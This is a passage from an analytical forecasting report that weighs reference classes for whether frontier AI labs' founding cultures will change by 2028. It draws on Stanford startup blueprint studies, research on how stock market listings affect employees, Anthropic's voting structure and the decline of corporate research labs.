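The other error is to choose the class that gives the answer one already wanted. Courtney and colleagues warn that executives naturally fix on the analogy that best supports what they would like to do. Forecasters can do the same without noticing, because they have many classes to choose from. They can require or ignore each of the seven features, which makes 128 possible classes even before they consider different definitions of "fast growth". Someone who is sure that Anthropic's culture will erode can probably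 find a class with a base rate of 70%, and someone who admires the company can probably find one with 20%.

To prevent this, the forecaster should write down the features, the cut-off for each and the list of cases before looking up any outcomes. The transit article recommends justifying the definition of similarity, testing alternative groupings and reporting how much they change the result. Fixing the features in advance works less well for famous companies, because forecasters already know roughly how they turned out, so a complete list of cases also helps here.

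It also helps to have different people judge the cases and work out the forecast. In *Structured analogies for forecasting*, Green and Armstrong (2007) tested a procedure in which experts list past cases, rate how similar each one is and note which outcome it points to. An administrator then works out the forecast, so the experts can't adjust it to suit themselves. For decisions in eight conflicts, 46% of these forecasts were correct, compared with 32% of the experts' unaided forecasts, which were little better than chance.

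### The five groups compared

The table describes a typical member of each candidate group. Individual organizations differ, so a forecaster should check each one's features before including it.

| Feature | Venture-backed startups | Corporate research labs | National laboratories | Defense contractors | Pharmaceutical firms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Growth in staff | Often very fast | Depends on parent's budget | Usually slow after the early years | Follows contracts | Usually slow, or by merger |
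| Source of money | Venture investors | Parent company | Government budget | Government contracts | Drug sales and shareholders |
| Founders' control | High at first, then diluted | Low; parent decides | None through ownership | Rare at large firms | Rare at large firms |
| Outside power to stop a product | Weak in most industries | Parent can cancel | Government can cancel | Customer can cancel | Regulator must approve new drugs |
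| Secrecy | Trade secrets | Trade secrets, some publication | Classified work at weapons labs | Classified work common | Trade secrets, but public patents |
| How easily staff can leave | Easy, but may forfeit shares | Usually easy | Harder at remote sites | Easier between cleared employers | Fairly easy near industry hubs |
| Severity of possible harm | Usually limited | Usually limited | Mass deaths at weapons labs | Deaths from weapons | Deaths of patients |

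On current evidence, the most important features for a comparison group to share are the source of money, growth in staff and founders' control. Gornall and colleagues found that employees' satisfaction with culture fell after buyouts, and researchers have followed startups' employment blueprints as the companies grew and founders left. These studies cover many companies and measure something close to the outcome being forecast.

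The order of the other four features is a matter of judgment. Outside power to stop a product probably comes next, because it forces a company to hire particular people and give them authority. Ease of leaving and secrecy follow, because ease of leaving can affect culture in either direction and secrecy usually comes with government work. Severity of harm comes last for a forecast that ends in 2028, but a serious accident before then would be a good reason to move it up.

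## How often startup founders' ways of running a company survive

Of the comparison groups, venture-backed startups come closest to having a measured base rate. In 1994, researchers at Stanford University began the Stanford Project on Emerging Companies, visiting young technology companies in Silicon Valley to find out how their founders had intended to employ people and whether those plans had lasted.

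The companies worked on computers, telecommunications, semiconductors, or medical and biological technology. To be eligible, a company needed at least 10 employees and could be no more than ten years old. In the first round, described in *The Road Taken*, Baron, Burton and Hannan (1996) identified 676 eligible companies, approached 250 and persuaded 100 to take part. More joined later. In *Organizational identities and the hazard of change*, Hannan, Baron and colleagues (2006) had the information they needed on blueprints for 156 companies.

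The researchers asked a founder of each company what model of organization he or she had started with, and asked the current chief executive about the present one. They counted a blueprint as changed if the two answers differed. The typical firm was six years old at the first visit, according to *Labor Pains* (Baron, Hannan and Burton, 2001), so the count covers roughly a company's first six years. The researchers followed the companies until June 2001 to record events such as failures and stock market listings, but didn't measure the blueprints again.

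### The three parts of a blueprint

The interviews were open-ended, and the researchers worked out the categories from the transcripts. Founders' answers varied in three main ways, which are the three parts of the blueprint in the question about AI labs.

Founders differed on attachment, meaning why people stay at a company. Some counted on a family feeling, which the researchers labeled "love". One of these founders had learned from Bill Hewlett, co-founder of Hewlett-Packard, who still cooked hamburgers at the company picnic. Others counted on interesting work, or on money alone, as in one founder's model of "you work, you get paid."

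Founders selected applicants for their ability to do an immediate task, their long-term potential, or their fit with existing employees. They controlled work through colleagues and a shared culture, professional standards, formal procedures, or direct supervision.

Three kinds of attachment, three of selection and four of control make 36 possible combinations. Five of them were common enough for the researchers to name.

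| Type | Why people stay | What the company selects for | What controls the work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Star | Challenging work | Long-term potential | Professional standards |
| Engineering | Challenging work | Skills for the task | Colleagues and culture |
| Commitment | Love | Cultural fit | Colleagues and culture |
| Bureaucracy | Challenging work | Skills for the task | Formal procedures |
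| Autocracy | Money | Skills for the task | Direct oversight |

The star type resembles academic science. Baron and colleagues found it at 42% of the medical technology and research firms but under 2% of the others, so it plausibly describes an AI lab built around elite researchers. A lab that recruits people who believe in its mission and screens them for fit would be closer to the commitment type.

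### What became of 156 founders' blueprints

Hannan and colleagues compared each founder's type with the later chief executive's. In the table, "no clear type" means any of the other 31 combinations.

| Founder's type | Firms | Same type later | Became a bureaucracy | Became another named type | No clear type later |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Commitment | 11 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Star | 13 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
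| Engineering | 49 | 25 | 12 | 1 | 11 |
| Bureaucracy | 8 | 5 | n/a | 2 | 1 |
| Autocracy | 5 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| No clear type | 70 | 48 | 8 | 14 | n/a |
| All | 156 | 94 | 21 | 18 | 23 |

The types matched in 94 firms, or 60%, which suggests that the other 40% had changed. But when Hannan and colleagues measure the effects of change later in the same paper, they count 75 firms as changed, or 48% (their text says 49%).

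The gap comes from how the types are defined. Each named type fixes all three parts of the blueprint, so a company that kept its named type can't have changed any of them. But a company with no clear type can move from one unnamed combination to another and still have no clear type. The 13 extra firms are therefore almost certainly among the 48 that had no clear type at either date.

The question about AI labs requires two of the three parts to change, so the right base rate is the share of firms that changed at least two parts, rather than 40% or 48%. Hannan and colleagues don't report that share, but their averages put limits on it. The average firm changed 0.73 parts, which makes 114 changes across the 156 firms. If 75 firms changed at least one part each, 39 further changes remain. These could be spread across 39 firms, or as few as 20 if 19 firms changed all three parts and one changed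 two. So between 13% and 25% of firms changed two or more parts. The range covers about six years, so a forecast to the end of 2028 has to adjust for the shorter period.

Because of the threshold, whether a firm's change counts depends on the founder's original type. Twelve of the 49 engineering firms became bureaucracies, by far the largest shift between two named types. But those types differ only in control, so none of the twelve would count as a yes. A star firm that became a bureaucracy would count, because it would have changed selection as well as control. A commitment firm that became a bureaucracy would have changed all three parts, but none of the 11 commitment firms did.

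This weakens the argument that growth alone could make the answer yes. At a lab that already hired people for specific skills, growth might only make supervision more formal.

### When someone else takes over from the founder

Companies that had hired a chief executive from outside were much more likely to have changed their blueprints. Hannan and colleagues' counts imply that 42 of these 60 firms (70%) had changed at least one part, compared with 33 of the other 96 (34%).

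For the roughly 100 companies that also reported staff turnover, Baron and colleagues give figures that match the two-part threshold. Of the companies that a founder still led, 12% had changed two or more parts, compared with 40% of those with a different leader. The 12% is the closest match for Anthropic, which a founder still leads, but it represents only about five companies.

Startups often lose their founders. The Angel Capital Association's *Are CEO Transitions Really That Big Of A Deal?* cites the business scholar Noam Wasserman's data on 10,000 startups, a quarter of which had replaced their chief executive by the time they raised a Series A, usually the first large round of venture capital. About 40% of founders leave before their company lists on the stock market, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *What Happens to a Business When the Founder Leaves*. *Prominent Investor Influence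 on Startup* describes Hellmann and Puri's study of 170 Californian startups, in which companies with venture funding were more likely to have replaced a founder as chief executive.

A board may hire an outsider because it already wants to run the company differently, so losing the founder may not be what causes the blueprint to change. To isolate the effect of losing a founder, Danny Kim and Minjae Kim studied startups whose founders had died prematurely, since a death is rarely a consequence of the company's plans. In *Founder Turnover and Organizational Change* (2023), they found that startups became less likely to change after losing a founder, especially during a recession. Knowledge at Wharton puts the reduction at about 50%.

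Their explanation is that founders have the authority to push large changes through. The damage a death does to a company may also play a part. The NBER's *Assessing the Importance of Key Personnel at Startup Firms* summarizes a study that compared 25,000 startups that lost a founder or early employee to premature death with similar startups that did not. Losing a member of the founding team was associated with a 15% fall in employment and a 31% fall in revenue, and the harm lasted at least a decade.

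The Stanford figures and the research on deaths are compatible if it matters why the founder left. A forecaster should raise the probability of a yes if investors push out a lab's founders to run it differently, but has much less reason to raise it after a sudden death. The research on deaths may also concern a different kind of change. Knowledge at Wharton's example of a founder who resisted change is Tim Westergren, who for years refused to change the business model of his music service, Pandora. A company can replace its business model and still hire and supervise people as before.

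### What happened to the companies that changed

Companies that changed their blueprint were roughly three times as likely to fail in a given month as companies that kept it, after Hannan and colleagues allowed for industry, revenue and other differences. The researchers counted a company as failed if it closed, vanished without trace, or sold itself on terms that commentators described as a failure. By June 2001, 28 of the 154 companies in this analysis had failed. Hiring an outside chief executive without changing the blueprint had no detectable effect on the chance of failure.

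With so few failures, "tripled" is a loose estimate. The published figures imply a 95% range from about 1.2 times to about nine times.

The cause of the failures is also uncertain, because companies in trouble may be more likely to change how they employ people. Rigoglioso (2007), in an article for Stanford's business school, reports that startups sometimes tightened controls under pressure from investors, particularly when money was short. Michael Hannan told her that companies often change how they manage employees to cut costs. If so, a lack of money may explain some of the failures.

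Research on replacing founders shows how misleading such a correlation can be. *Founder Replacement and Startup Performance*, by Ewens and Marx, found that startups that replaced a founder did worse on average. Ewens and Marx then estimated the effect of replacing a founder using changes in 14 US states' laws on non-compete agreements, which stop employees from joining a rival. These laws affect how easily a startup can hire an outside executive, but have little to do with how good the startup is. Founders were less likely to lose their jobs where the agreements became easier to enforce, according to an article on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. By this estimate, replacing a founder improved a startup's performance.

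Chen (2021), in *New Firm Performance and the Replacement of Founder-CEOs*, found that among 4,172 Danish startups, those that replaced the founder failed much more often, but the survivors among them grew considerably faster. Chen's explanation is that the worst and the best companies are the most likely to replace a founder. Nobody has run a comparable test on employment blueprints, so the Stanford result is weak evidence that changing would harm a lab.

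The evidence that people leave after a change is somewhat better. Annual staff turnover averaged about 13% in the Stanford companies. In Baron and colleagues' simplest model, the square root of a company's turnover rate is 2.594 plus 0.660 for each part of the blueprint that changed. Squaring the result gives about 7% for a company that changed nothing, 15% for one that changed two parts and 21% for one that changed all three. (They describe the effect of changing all three parts as 3.9 percentage points, but they squared only the added amount. The difference between the two predicted rates is about 14 points.)

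Baron and colleagues think that most of those who left were long-serving employees. They couldn't observe this directly, so they looked at how long the remaining staff had worked there. For each part that changed, the share of staff with five years or more at the company was 4.6 percentage points lower, and the share who had arrived in the past six months was 5.1 points higher. These comparisons adjust for recent turnover, so the differences don't just reflect more people leaving.

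Newer and much larger records show the same pattern. *The Evolving Impact of Founders on Startup Employee Retention* (2026), a working paper that uses US Census data, finds that turnover rises when a founder leaves. The effect is stronger at older and larger startups, and among employees who had worked with the founder for longer. If several early employees left an AI lab, that would therefore be a reason to check whether the blueprint has changed, though not proof that it has.

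### How far to trust the count

Founders described their original plans years later, and they may have adjusted the story to suit what the company became. But their recollections predicted how many managers and administrators a company had when the researchers visited, while the current chief executive's blueprint did not. This is some evidence against such adjustment, because if founders had been describing the present company, the chief executive's blueprint should have been the better predictor.

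But the same result casts doubt on the other half of the comparison. If a chief executive's stated blueprint is unrelated to how much administration the company has, it may also be a poor measure of how the company employs people. Some of the apparent changes may be differences of opinion between two people. At many founder-led companies, one person may have answered both questions, which would make the answers more alike and could explain part of the gap between 12% and 40%.

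Coding the answers added more error. Only about two-thirds of the founders in the first round could describe any blueprint for employing people. When an answer was unclear, the coders defaulted to skills, challenging work and control by colleagues, which together make the engineering type, so some of the 49 engineering founders may have had no particular plan. Two vague answers would also count as a match, which makes blueprints look more stable than they were.

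Coding mistakes work in the other direction. A company's two blueprints have six parts in total, so if coders recorded each part wrongly 5% of the time, a company that changed nothing would have about a 26% chance of at least one error, which would usually make it appear to have changed. It would have less than a 3% chance of appearing to have changed in two or more parts. This is a good reason to prefer the two-part threshold, even though it leaves fewer changed companies to learn from.

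The Stanford sample omits companies that failed before the researchers arrived. If changing the blueprint makes failure more likely, those companies had changed theirs more often than the survivors, and the true rate of change is higher than 48%. A large AI lab that changed its blueprint would probably still exist in 2028, so the forecaster should count companies that changed and then failed, and treat the Stanford rate as somewhat low.

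There are too few firms of each type to rank the types by how often they survived. Seven of 11 commitment firms (64%) kept their type, with a 95% range of about 35% to 85%. Six of 13 star firms did, with a range of about 23% to 71%. Small differences in coding also matter. In their 2001 paper, Baron and colleagues report that six of 11 commitment firms kept their type, which lowers the rate from 64% to 55%.

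The companies also belong to a particular period. Those in the first round were founded between 1984 and 1992, when founders had Hewlett-Packard as a model. A founder in 2021 might have had Google instead. Hannan and colleagues found that changing blueprints did similar harm in the boom of the late 1990s and the bust that followed. However, they had measured the blueprints before the bust, so this doesn't show that blueprints change equally often in good times and bad.

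### How well the startups match the labs

Hannan and colleagues looked for features that predicted which startups were most likely to change and found only industry, revenue and age, so any adjustment for other features rests mainly on judgment.

The startups are a good match for frontier AI labs on staff mobility. The Stanford researchers describe a labor market so tight that employees lost almost nothing by leaving a company, and AI researchers with offers from rival labs are in much the same position.

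The startups grew, as the labs have, but far more slowly. Of the first 100 Stanford companies, 17 had at least 250 employees within about ten years of their founding. The median company that reported turnover had about 17 employees at the end of its first year and about 40 in a typical later year. Hannan told Rigoglioso that bureaucratic and autocratic models work better as a company gets larger, which is a reason to put a lab's probability of change above the startups' rate.

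The companies in the Stanford study are a poor match for Anthropic in size. The largest in the turnover data had about 1,660 employees, less than a third of Anthropic's headcount in September 2026, so the study has no cases of a company with 5,000 employees keeping or dropping its founder's blueprint. Labs may also have already made the changes that come with size, and the Stanford rate doesn't show how often companies return to an old blueprint.

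The companies that had not yet listed averaged about $12 million in revenue, while Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in six months. A lab with that much revenue, or with investment on OpenAI's scale, is less likely to run short of cash and tighten its controls to satisfy investors. This should lower the probability, at least while investors remain willing to pay for computing. The voting majority that Anthropic's founders hold should also lower it.

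The stakes at these startups also differ from those at frontier labs. A faulty medical device can kill patients, but few of the startups made anything a government might want to control for national security. Government intervention could change whom a lab hires and how it supervises them, and the Stanford data contain almost nothing about how often that happens.

Anthropic, at five years old, is reasonably close in age to the companies studied, and OpenAI, founded in 2015, is slightly less so. Google DeepMind would not have qualified at any age because the researchers left out operating units of other companies. They did so because they couldn't measure how a parent company's practices had affected those units.

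## What a stock market listing does to employees' views

A reference class can consist of organizations, like the Stanford startups, or of events that happen to companies, such as a buyout or the death of a founder. For a class of events, the forecaster looks up what changed in the years after each one.

Forecasters can compare a company's record before and after an event, so its permanent peculiarities matter less. But this comparison only estimates how much the event changes things. Forecasters still need a starting probability from another source, which they can then adjust up or down for the event.

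The most useful event for forecasting cultural change at frontier labs is the initial public offering (IPO), when a company first sells shares to the public and lists them on a stock exchange. Anthropic listed on 19 November 2026, so a forecast to the end of 2028 is almost entirely about a newly listed company. If OpenAI lists in 2027 as planned, the same forecast will cover at most its first two years on the market.

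### Employer reviews before and after

The largest study of this kind is *How Does Going Public Affect Employee Satisfaction?* (2025), by the business school researchers Li and Pinto. They used 3.7 million Glassdoor reviews from 2008 to 2022 to compare companies that listed with companies that did not. Their method, difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in ratings at companies that did not list from the change over the same period at companies that did. For example, if ratings fell by 0.3 points at the companies that listed and by 0.1 points at the others, they would attribute a fall of 0.2 points to the listing.

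*The Hidden Cost of Going Public*, the researchers' summary of their results on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, reports that employee satisfaction fell after a listing and stayed lower for years. The largest drops were in ratings of senior management (10%) and work-life balance (6.6%).

Difference-in-differences gives the right answer only if the two groups' ratings would have moved together without a listing. Li and Pinto found no decline in the months and years before a listing, which is fairly good evidence that the ratings would have done so. It's still possible that companies list at a high point, just before working there would have become less pleasant anyway.

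The fall in satisfaction came from employees who had joined before the listing. People hired afterwards were about as satisfied as employees of private companies. Li and Pinto think this shows that changes inside the company caused the fall, rather than a change in who worked there. Length of service could also explain some of it, unless the comparison adjusts for that. Employees who joined before the listing have worked there longer than those hired after it, and new employees tend to give higher ratings wherever they work.

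These results help answer the sample question of whether Anthropic's Glassdoor culture rating will be at least 0.3 points lower in 2028 than in 2026. If the two largest drops were in other ratings, culture ratings fell by less than 6.6% on average, which is less than 0.26 points for a company with a culture rating of 4.0.

New staff would dilute the fall further. If Anthropic doubles its headcount from 5,300 in two years, and 13% of its earlier staff leave each year (the average turnover at the Stanford companies), about 38% of its employees will have joined before the listing. If only their ratings drop, by 0.26 points, and reviewers are typical of the staff, the company's average rating will fall by about 0.1 points. Companies vary, so a fall of 0.3 points is still possible, but a forecaster shouldn't expect one just because Anthropic has listed.

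Li and Pinto attribute much of the effect to regulation. US listed companies must report to investors every quarter and maintain internal controls over their accounts. The securities regulator estimates that these companies spend a total of 14.2 million hours a year preparing the reports. Consistent with this explanation, satisfaction fell about 2.5 times as much among managers and compliance staff, who do this work, as among employees in general. It also fell more at small companies, where the same rules take up a larger share of everyone's time.

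A 2012 change in US law provided a further test by easing the requirements that "emerging growth companies" face when they list. Employee satisfaction at these companies fell by only about half as much as at other newly listed companies. Size doesn't explain the difference, because emerging growth companies are smaller than the others, and small companies otherwise had larger falls.

Anthropic did not check the emerging growth company box on its registration statement, so it has to meet the full requirements. But it is large, and most of its researchers and engineers will never work on a quarterly report. If regulation is the main cause, the average employee there should notice less difference than the average employee in the study.

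Li and Pinto accept that regulation probably isn't the whole explanation. They also mention pressure to meet quarterly earnings targets, more formal management and less autonomy. These other causes matter more for the question about founders' employment blueprints, because a company can add a large accounting department without changing how it selects and supervises researchers, while more formal management changes one of the blueprint's three parts.

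### Perceived integrity at listed companies

Satisfaction depends on pay and hours as well as values. In their 2013 paper, Guiso and colleagues used a narrower measure of whether employees thought top managers acted with integrity. Scores were 0.21 standard deviations lower at listed companies than at private ones with a similar industry, location, size and workforce. This is a small difference. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average listed company scored higher than about 42% of private companies, compared with 50% if there were no difference.

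They suggest several reasons for this. When a chief executive visibly punishes someone for breaking the company's norms, other employees are warned. At a listed company, investors also see the punishment and may suspect other violations, so the executive is tempted to play the violation down. Investors also seem slow to recognize the value of trustworthy management. Companies on a well-known list of the best employers went on to earn unusually high stock returns, which suggests that their shares had been underpriced. An executive who wants a high share price in the short term therefore has less reason to protect the company's integrity.

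These comparisons are between different companies, so they can't establish that listing lowered any company's score. Companies with less scrupulous managers may be more eager to list. If employees of private companies are happier in general, the halo effect could also explain part of the gap.

Greg Smith's complaint about Goldman Sachs is no better evidence. In the book he wrote after resigning, he seems to have blamed the bank's change from a partnership to a listed company. But he resigned in 2012, thirteen years after the listing and four years after the 2008 financial crisis.

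Guiso and colleagues found that venture-backed companies did not seem to lose any integrity when they listed, one exception that could matter for AI labs.

### When venture investors leave

Evidence on employee satisfaction at venture-backed companies suggests the opposite. *Venture Capitalists and Employee Satisfaction* (Lambert, Phalippou and Scivoletto, 2024) uses about a million Glassdoor reviews of some 7,500 US companies from 2012 to 2022. In that period, 145 of the venture-backed companies went public, as did 96 companies without venture or private-equity investors. The comparison of ratings before and after listing includes only reviews by current employees who had joined before the listing. Satisfaction fell slowly at the venture-backed companies and did not recover, while at the others it did not change.

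The two results may be compatible. Companies with venture investors started with high ratings, around 4 out of 5, and were still above the overall average of 3.6 after the investors left. Guiso and colleagues compared listed companies with private ones, so a venture-backed company could lose some of its employees' goodwill after listing and still look no worse than a typical private company. Integrity and satisfaction are also different, so one could fall without the other.

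The comparison over time is more relevant to a forecast about Anthropic, because the question is whether the company will change. But Lambert and colleagues say they cannot prove causation, since employees choose where to work and when to leave. Their evidence for a real effect includes the finding that ratings did not change as the investors' departure approached. Ratings fell more when the investors sold out completely and when the chief executive changed as the investors left, and they fell less at technology companies. Anthropic is a technology company still led by one of its founders, so its fall should be smaller than average.

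Lambert and colleagues also sorted employees' written comments by topic, which gives some idea of what employees missed. Employees of venture-backed companies were more likely than others to praise their company's supportive culture, growth and hiring. After the investors left through a listing or a sale, the extra praise for growth halved. The extra praise for culture and hiring fell only slightly overall, but it halved among employees outside white-collar jobs.

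A lower star rating after a listing may mostly mean that the company is growing more slowly. This is a good reason not to treat a fall in Anthropic's overall rating as evidence that its blueprint has changed. A forecaster could instead count how many comments mention hiring, supervision or reasons for staying.

### Who leaves and who joins

Employees who dislike working for a listed company may leave, and ratings by current employees then exclude their opinions. Babina, Ouimet and Zarutskie (2020) used US Census records in *IPOs, Human Capital, and Labor Reallocation* to follow people who left for startups. They compared companies that completed an IPO with companies that filed for one and then withdrew.

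Companies that withdraw may be weaker to begin with, so the economists also used how the Nasdaq performed in the 60 days after each filing. When prices fall, more companies withdraw, including good places to work. Differences in departures that follow from these market movements are therefore more likely to be effects of the listing itself.

By this method, completing an IPO raised the share of employees who left for important jobs at startups by more than five percentage points. The effect was strongest in high-tech industries and among younger and better-paid employees. Newly listed companies did not make up for the loss by hiring more people from startups.

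The direction of this result is more reliable than its size. Across all the companies that filed, an average of only 2.3% of employees left for such jobs in the following three years. An effect of five percentage points is more than twice that, so a typical listing is unlikely to have an effect that large. The estimate may apply mainly to companies whose decision to list depended on market conditions. Anthropic, which completed the largest IPO on record, may not have been one of them.

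Babina and colleagues think enterprising employees leave because listed companies face pressure for short-term profits and take fewer risks with new ideas. Money is another possible reason, since early employees can sell their shares after a listing and live on the proceeds while they start companies. If money is the reason, people may leave a newly listed lab even if the work hasn't changed, though their departure could then change the culture.

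The companies' headcounts also grew by more than 22% a year for three years after filing. At that rate, about a third of employees would be new after two years even if nobody left. New employees received larger raises on joining than earlier recruits had, while the pay of existing staff did not change significantly. People who join for a large raise may stay for different reasons than people who joined a risky startup.

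This is more relevant to the blueprint question than the ratings are, because it concerns why people join and stay. A listing can also affect how a company controls work. Lambert and colleagues cite a 2022 review in which the economist Shai Bernstein concluded that newly listed companies add internal controls and processes, focus more on profit and become less innovative.

A listing therefore puts pressure on at least two parts of the blueprint, attachment and control, and the question requires two parts to change. But these studies counted departures, raises and ratings. None coded companies' blueprints before and after a listing, so a forecaster has to guess how often the pressure moves a company from one category to another. A modest increase over the rate for private companies is reasonable, but doubling the rate would need better evidence.

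### Who can vote at Anthropic

The usual effects of a listing may not fully apply to a company whose new shareholders have little power. In its prospectus, Anthropic describes five classes of common stock.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Financial stake |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One per share, but at most 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes |
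| F (one share) | A company that the seven co-founders own | 50.1% on general matters, including the directors whom the trust does not choose | No |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Yes |

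The trust has up to five trustees, none with a financial interest in the company. It can appoint four of the seven directors, according to *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), and the founders' votes decide the other three. The founders vote their shares as a block. Any four of the seven founders can decide how the block votes, as Wise (2026) points out in *Anthropic IPO Live*.

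Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that if the founders don't reach a majority among themselves, their share of the vote is split in the same proportions as the public shareholders' votes. They lose that share once their group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. At least five of the seven would have to leave before the end of 2028 for the founders to lose control in the forecast period.

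The trust matters less to a forecast about employment. According to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. They influence how the company hires and supervises people mainly through the directors they choose and the advice they give. Mowshowitz adds that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, so the employees' shares give them some formal power over how the company is governed, though not over its ordinary decisions.

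### Whether the founders' votes weaken the effect

A stock market listing may affect employees' views less at Anthropic than at many other listed companies, because Anthropic's public shareholders can't replace directors who ignore them. The company warns in its prospectus that these shareholders generally won't affect the outcome of any vote, "regardless of how they vote". KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report on the filing, describes this as insulation from investor pressure. If the founders want to keep researchers on long projects with no obvious product, public shareholders can't outvote them.

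The founders also have less to gain from a high share price than their voting power might suggest. Lichtenberg's figures imply that each of the seven owns about 1.4% of the company, or roughly a tenth in total. Each has pledged to give away 80% of that stake. Guiso and colleagues found lower perceived integrity at listed companies with a large shareholder, and suspected that a focus on shareholder value was the cause. That explanation applies less well to founders who plan to give away most of their shares.

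But founders' voting control doesn't affect the best-supported causes of change in employees' views. A company controlled by its founders still has to file quarterly reports and maintain internal controls. Nasdaq exempts Anthropic, as a "controlled company", from some requirements about board committees, but those requirements affect few employees. Founders also can't use their votes to stop early employees from selling their shares and leaving, or to make new employees join for the reasons the early ones did.

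Shareholders without votes can still refuse to buy more shares. By Mowshowitz's count, Anthropic had about $131 billion in hand at the time of its filing, but it has promised to spend several times that on computing. The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) predicts that the company will spend its first years on the market asking investors for patience. If the share price fell far enough, the founders might decide for themselves to cut costs and tighten supervision. Employees who own shares would also be watching the price.

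Founder control is also fairly common among newly listed US technology companies. Lichtenberg cites data from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 15 of the 31 that listed in 2025 had more than one class of shares, which usually leaves founders with most of the votes. Over the previous four and a half decades, about 10% of newly listed companies across all industries had multiple share classes. Li and Pinto's data therefore probably include some companies where founders kept control, and the average effect already reflects them. A separate estimate for those companies would be more useful than an argument about how founders' voting control should change the effect.

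Employees may have more influence than the share classes give them. In November 2023 OpenAI's board used its legal authority to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly all of the company's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft (Fortune, 2026), and Altman was back within days. Anthropic's founders could face similar resistance if they tried to change how the company treats its researchers, but employees who joined after the listing might welcome the change.

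The founders' votes are a reason to expect less pressure from investors, but only a weak reason to expect a smaller change in employees' views. Anthropic's size, industry and continued leadership by a founder are better reasons to expect a smaller change, because the researchers found that satisfaction fell less at companies with similar features. None of this necessarily applies to OpenAI, which has a different structure and hasn't yet published the terms of a listing.

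### Satisfaction is not safety culture

The studies of listings don't support treating a fall in employee satisfaction as a sign that a lab is becoming less careful, because satisfaction and safety culture can move in opposite directions. An engineer may rate her employer lower because she now has to document every test before a model's release, even if the documents reveal faults she would have missed. A colleague whose shares have made him rich may rate the employer higher and be more reluctant to delay a release that investors are waiting for.

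The large fall among managers and compliance staff is a good example. At an AI lab, the equivalent group would include people who enforce safety rules. If their ratings dropped after a listing, executives might have begun to overrule them, or might have given them more authority and far more work. An outsider would have to read their comments, or talk to them, to find out which.

Perceived integrity is somewhat closer to safety culture, since a lab's safety commitments do little unless its managers keep them. But honest managers can still underestimate a danger, and their employees may trust them too much to object.

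## Corporate research labs and their parent companies

Google DeepMind and Meta's AI division have no shares of their own to list, so the evidence on newly listed companies helps little in forecasting their cultures. Their nearest predecessors are the research labs that large companies such as AT&T, DuPont and Xerox ran in the twentieth century. Several of those companies gave their scientists unusual freedom for decades and then withdrew much of it.

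### Why a company pays for research

A corporate lab usually earns little itself. Its parent company pays for it from profits on other products and hopes to get new products or cheaper ways of making existing ones in return. Researchers can pursue open-ended questions as long as the parent has money to spare and its managers think the company can use enough of the results.

Rivals can use the results too, particularly once the lab has published them. Arora, Belenzon and Sheer (2020), in *Knowledge spillovers and corporate investment in scientific research*, describe a model in which a company chooses the amount of research, r, that maximizes

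Π(d₀, d₁) − φ(r)d₀ − γr

Here d₀ is how much the company innovates and d₁ is how much its rival does. Π is the company's profit from sales, which falls as the rival innovates more. φ(r) is the cost of each unit of innovation, which falls as research, r, increases, and γ is the cost of each unit of research. But research also makes innovation cheaper for the rival, so d₁ tends to rise with r.

Suppose a lab costs $100 million a year, saves its parent $130 million in product development and helps rivals take $50 million of the parent's profits. The parent loses $20 million a year. A monopoly would have no rivals and would gain $30 million. If secrecy halved what the rivals took, the parent would gain $5 million. A company that faces more competition therefore has reason to cut research, tie it more closely to its own products or stop publishing it, and any of these would change what it is like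 to work at the lab.

Arora and colleagues tested the idea on 3,807 US manufacturing companies between 1980 and 2015, using patent citations to see who had used each company's research. Companies published more when their own patents cited their science and less when rivals' patents did, though the economists don't claim that one caused the other. *The Changing Structure of American Innovation* (Arora and Belenzon, 2023) reports that citations by rivals grew roughly tenfold between 1985 and 2015, while companies' citations of their own work grew roughly fivefold. That trend is in the direction the model would predict for a decline in research.

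### The decline in published research

Published papers are the part of a lab's research culture that outsiders can most easily count. A researcher who can publish answers partly to scientists elsewhere, who review her work. If she can't publish, her managers' opinion matters more. But a paper count is a narrow measure, because staff may be free to choose their projects at a secretive lab and not at one that publishes constantly.

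The main study is Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi's *The decline of science in corporate R&D*, which covers more than 4,000 listed US companies from 1980 to 2006 and about 450,000 scientific articles by their employees. Among companies that published at all, the average number of papers a year fell by about 60%, while the average number of patents across the sample roughly doubled.

Much of the fall came from new companies that published little. But companies that were already publishing in the early 1980s also cut back, by about 25% a decade, from roughly 19 papers a year to 14. The number of papers in the least influential journals hardly changed, so most of the decline was in more influential journals. At IBM, the annual count fell from 1,212 in 1992 to 602 in 2006, while its patents rose from 853 to 3,626. Arora and Belenzon report a similar change at DuPont, whose scientists published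 749 articles in 1994 and 245 in 2015.

The economists considered three explanations: in-house research had become less valuable to companies, it had become more expensive, or companies were still doing it but no longer publishing it. They favor the first because investors and acquiring companies came to place less value on a company's publications, although patents kept their value. If research had only become more expensive, existing research should have become more valuable. Secrecy should have reduced applied papers the most, because those are the most useful to competitors, but the largest fall was in journals that mostly publish basic science.

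This is a reasonable argument, though the economists say they can't rule out the other two explanations. They are less sure why research lost value. Companies may have found it easier to buy inventions from universities and startups, faced more competition, or had more impatient investors. The study doesn't test these possibilities against each other. It does show that patents kept citing scientific papers, and that the cited papers were no older than before, so science was still useful.

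One result is particularly relevant to DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014. When the companies in the study bought smaller companies between 1997 and 2004, the acquired researchers' output over the next three years was lower than before by about a third of the average. Acquisitions between 1985 and 1996 had no such effect.

None of this gives a base rate for the question about employment blueprints. A steady fall of 25% a decade is only about 6% in two years, but the same average could come from a few labs closing while many barely changed. A forecaster would do better to take the companies that were publishing in the early 1980s and count how many closed, merged or redirected their central lab in each two-year period.

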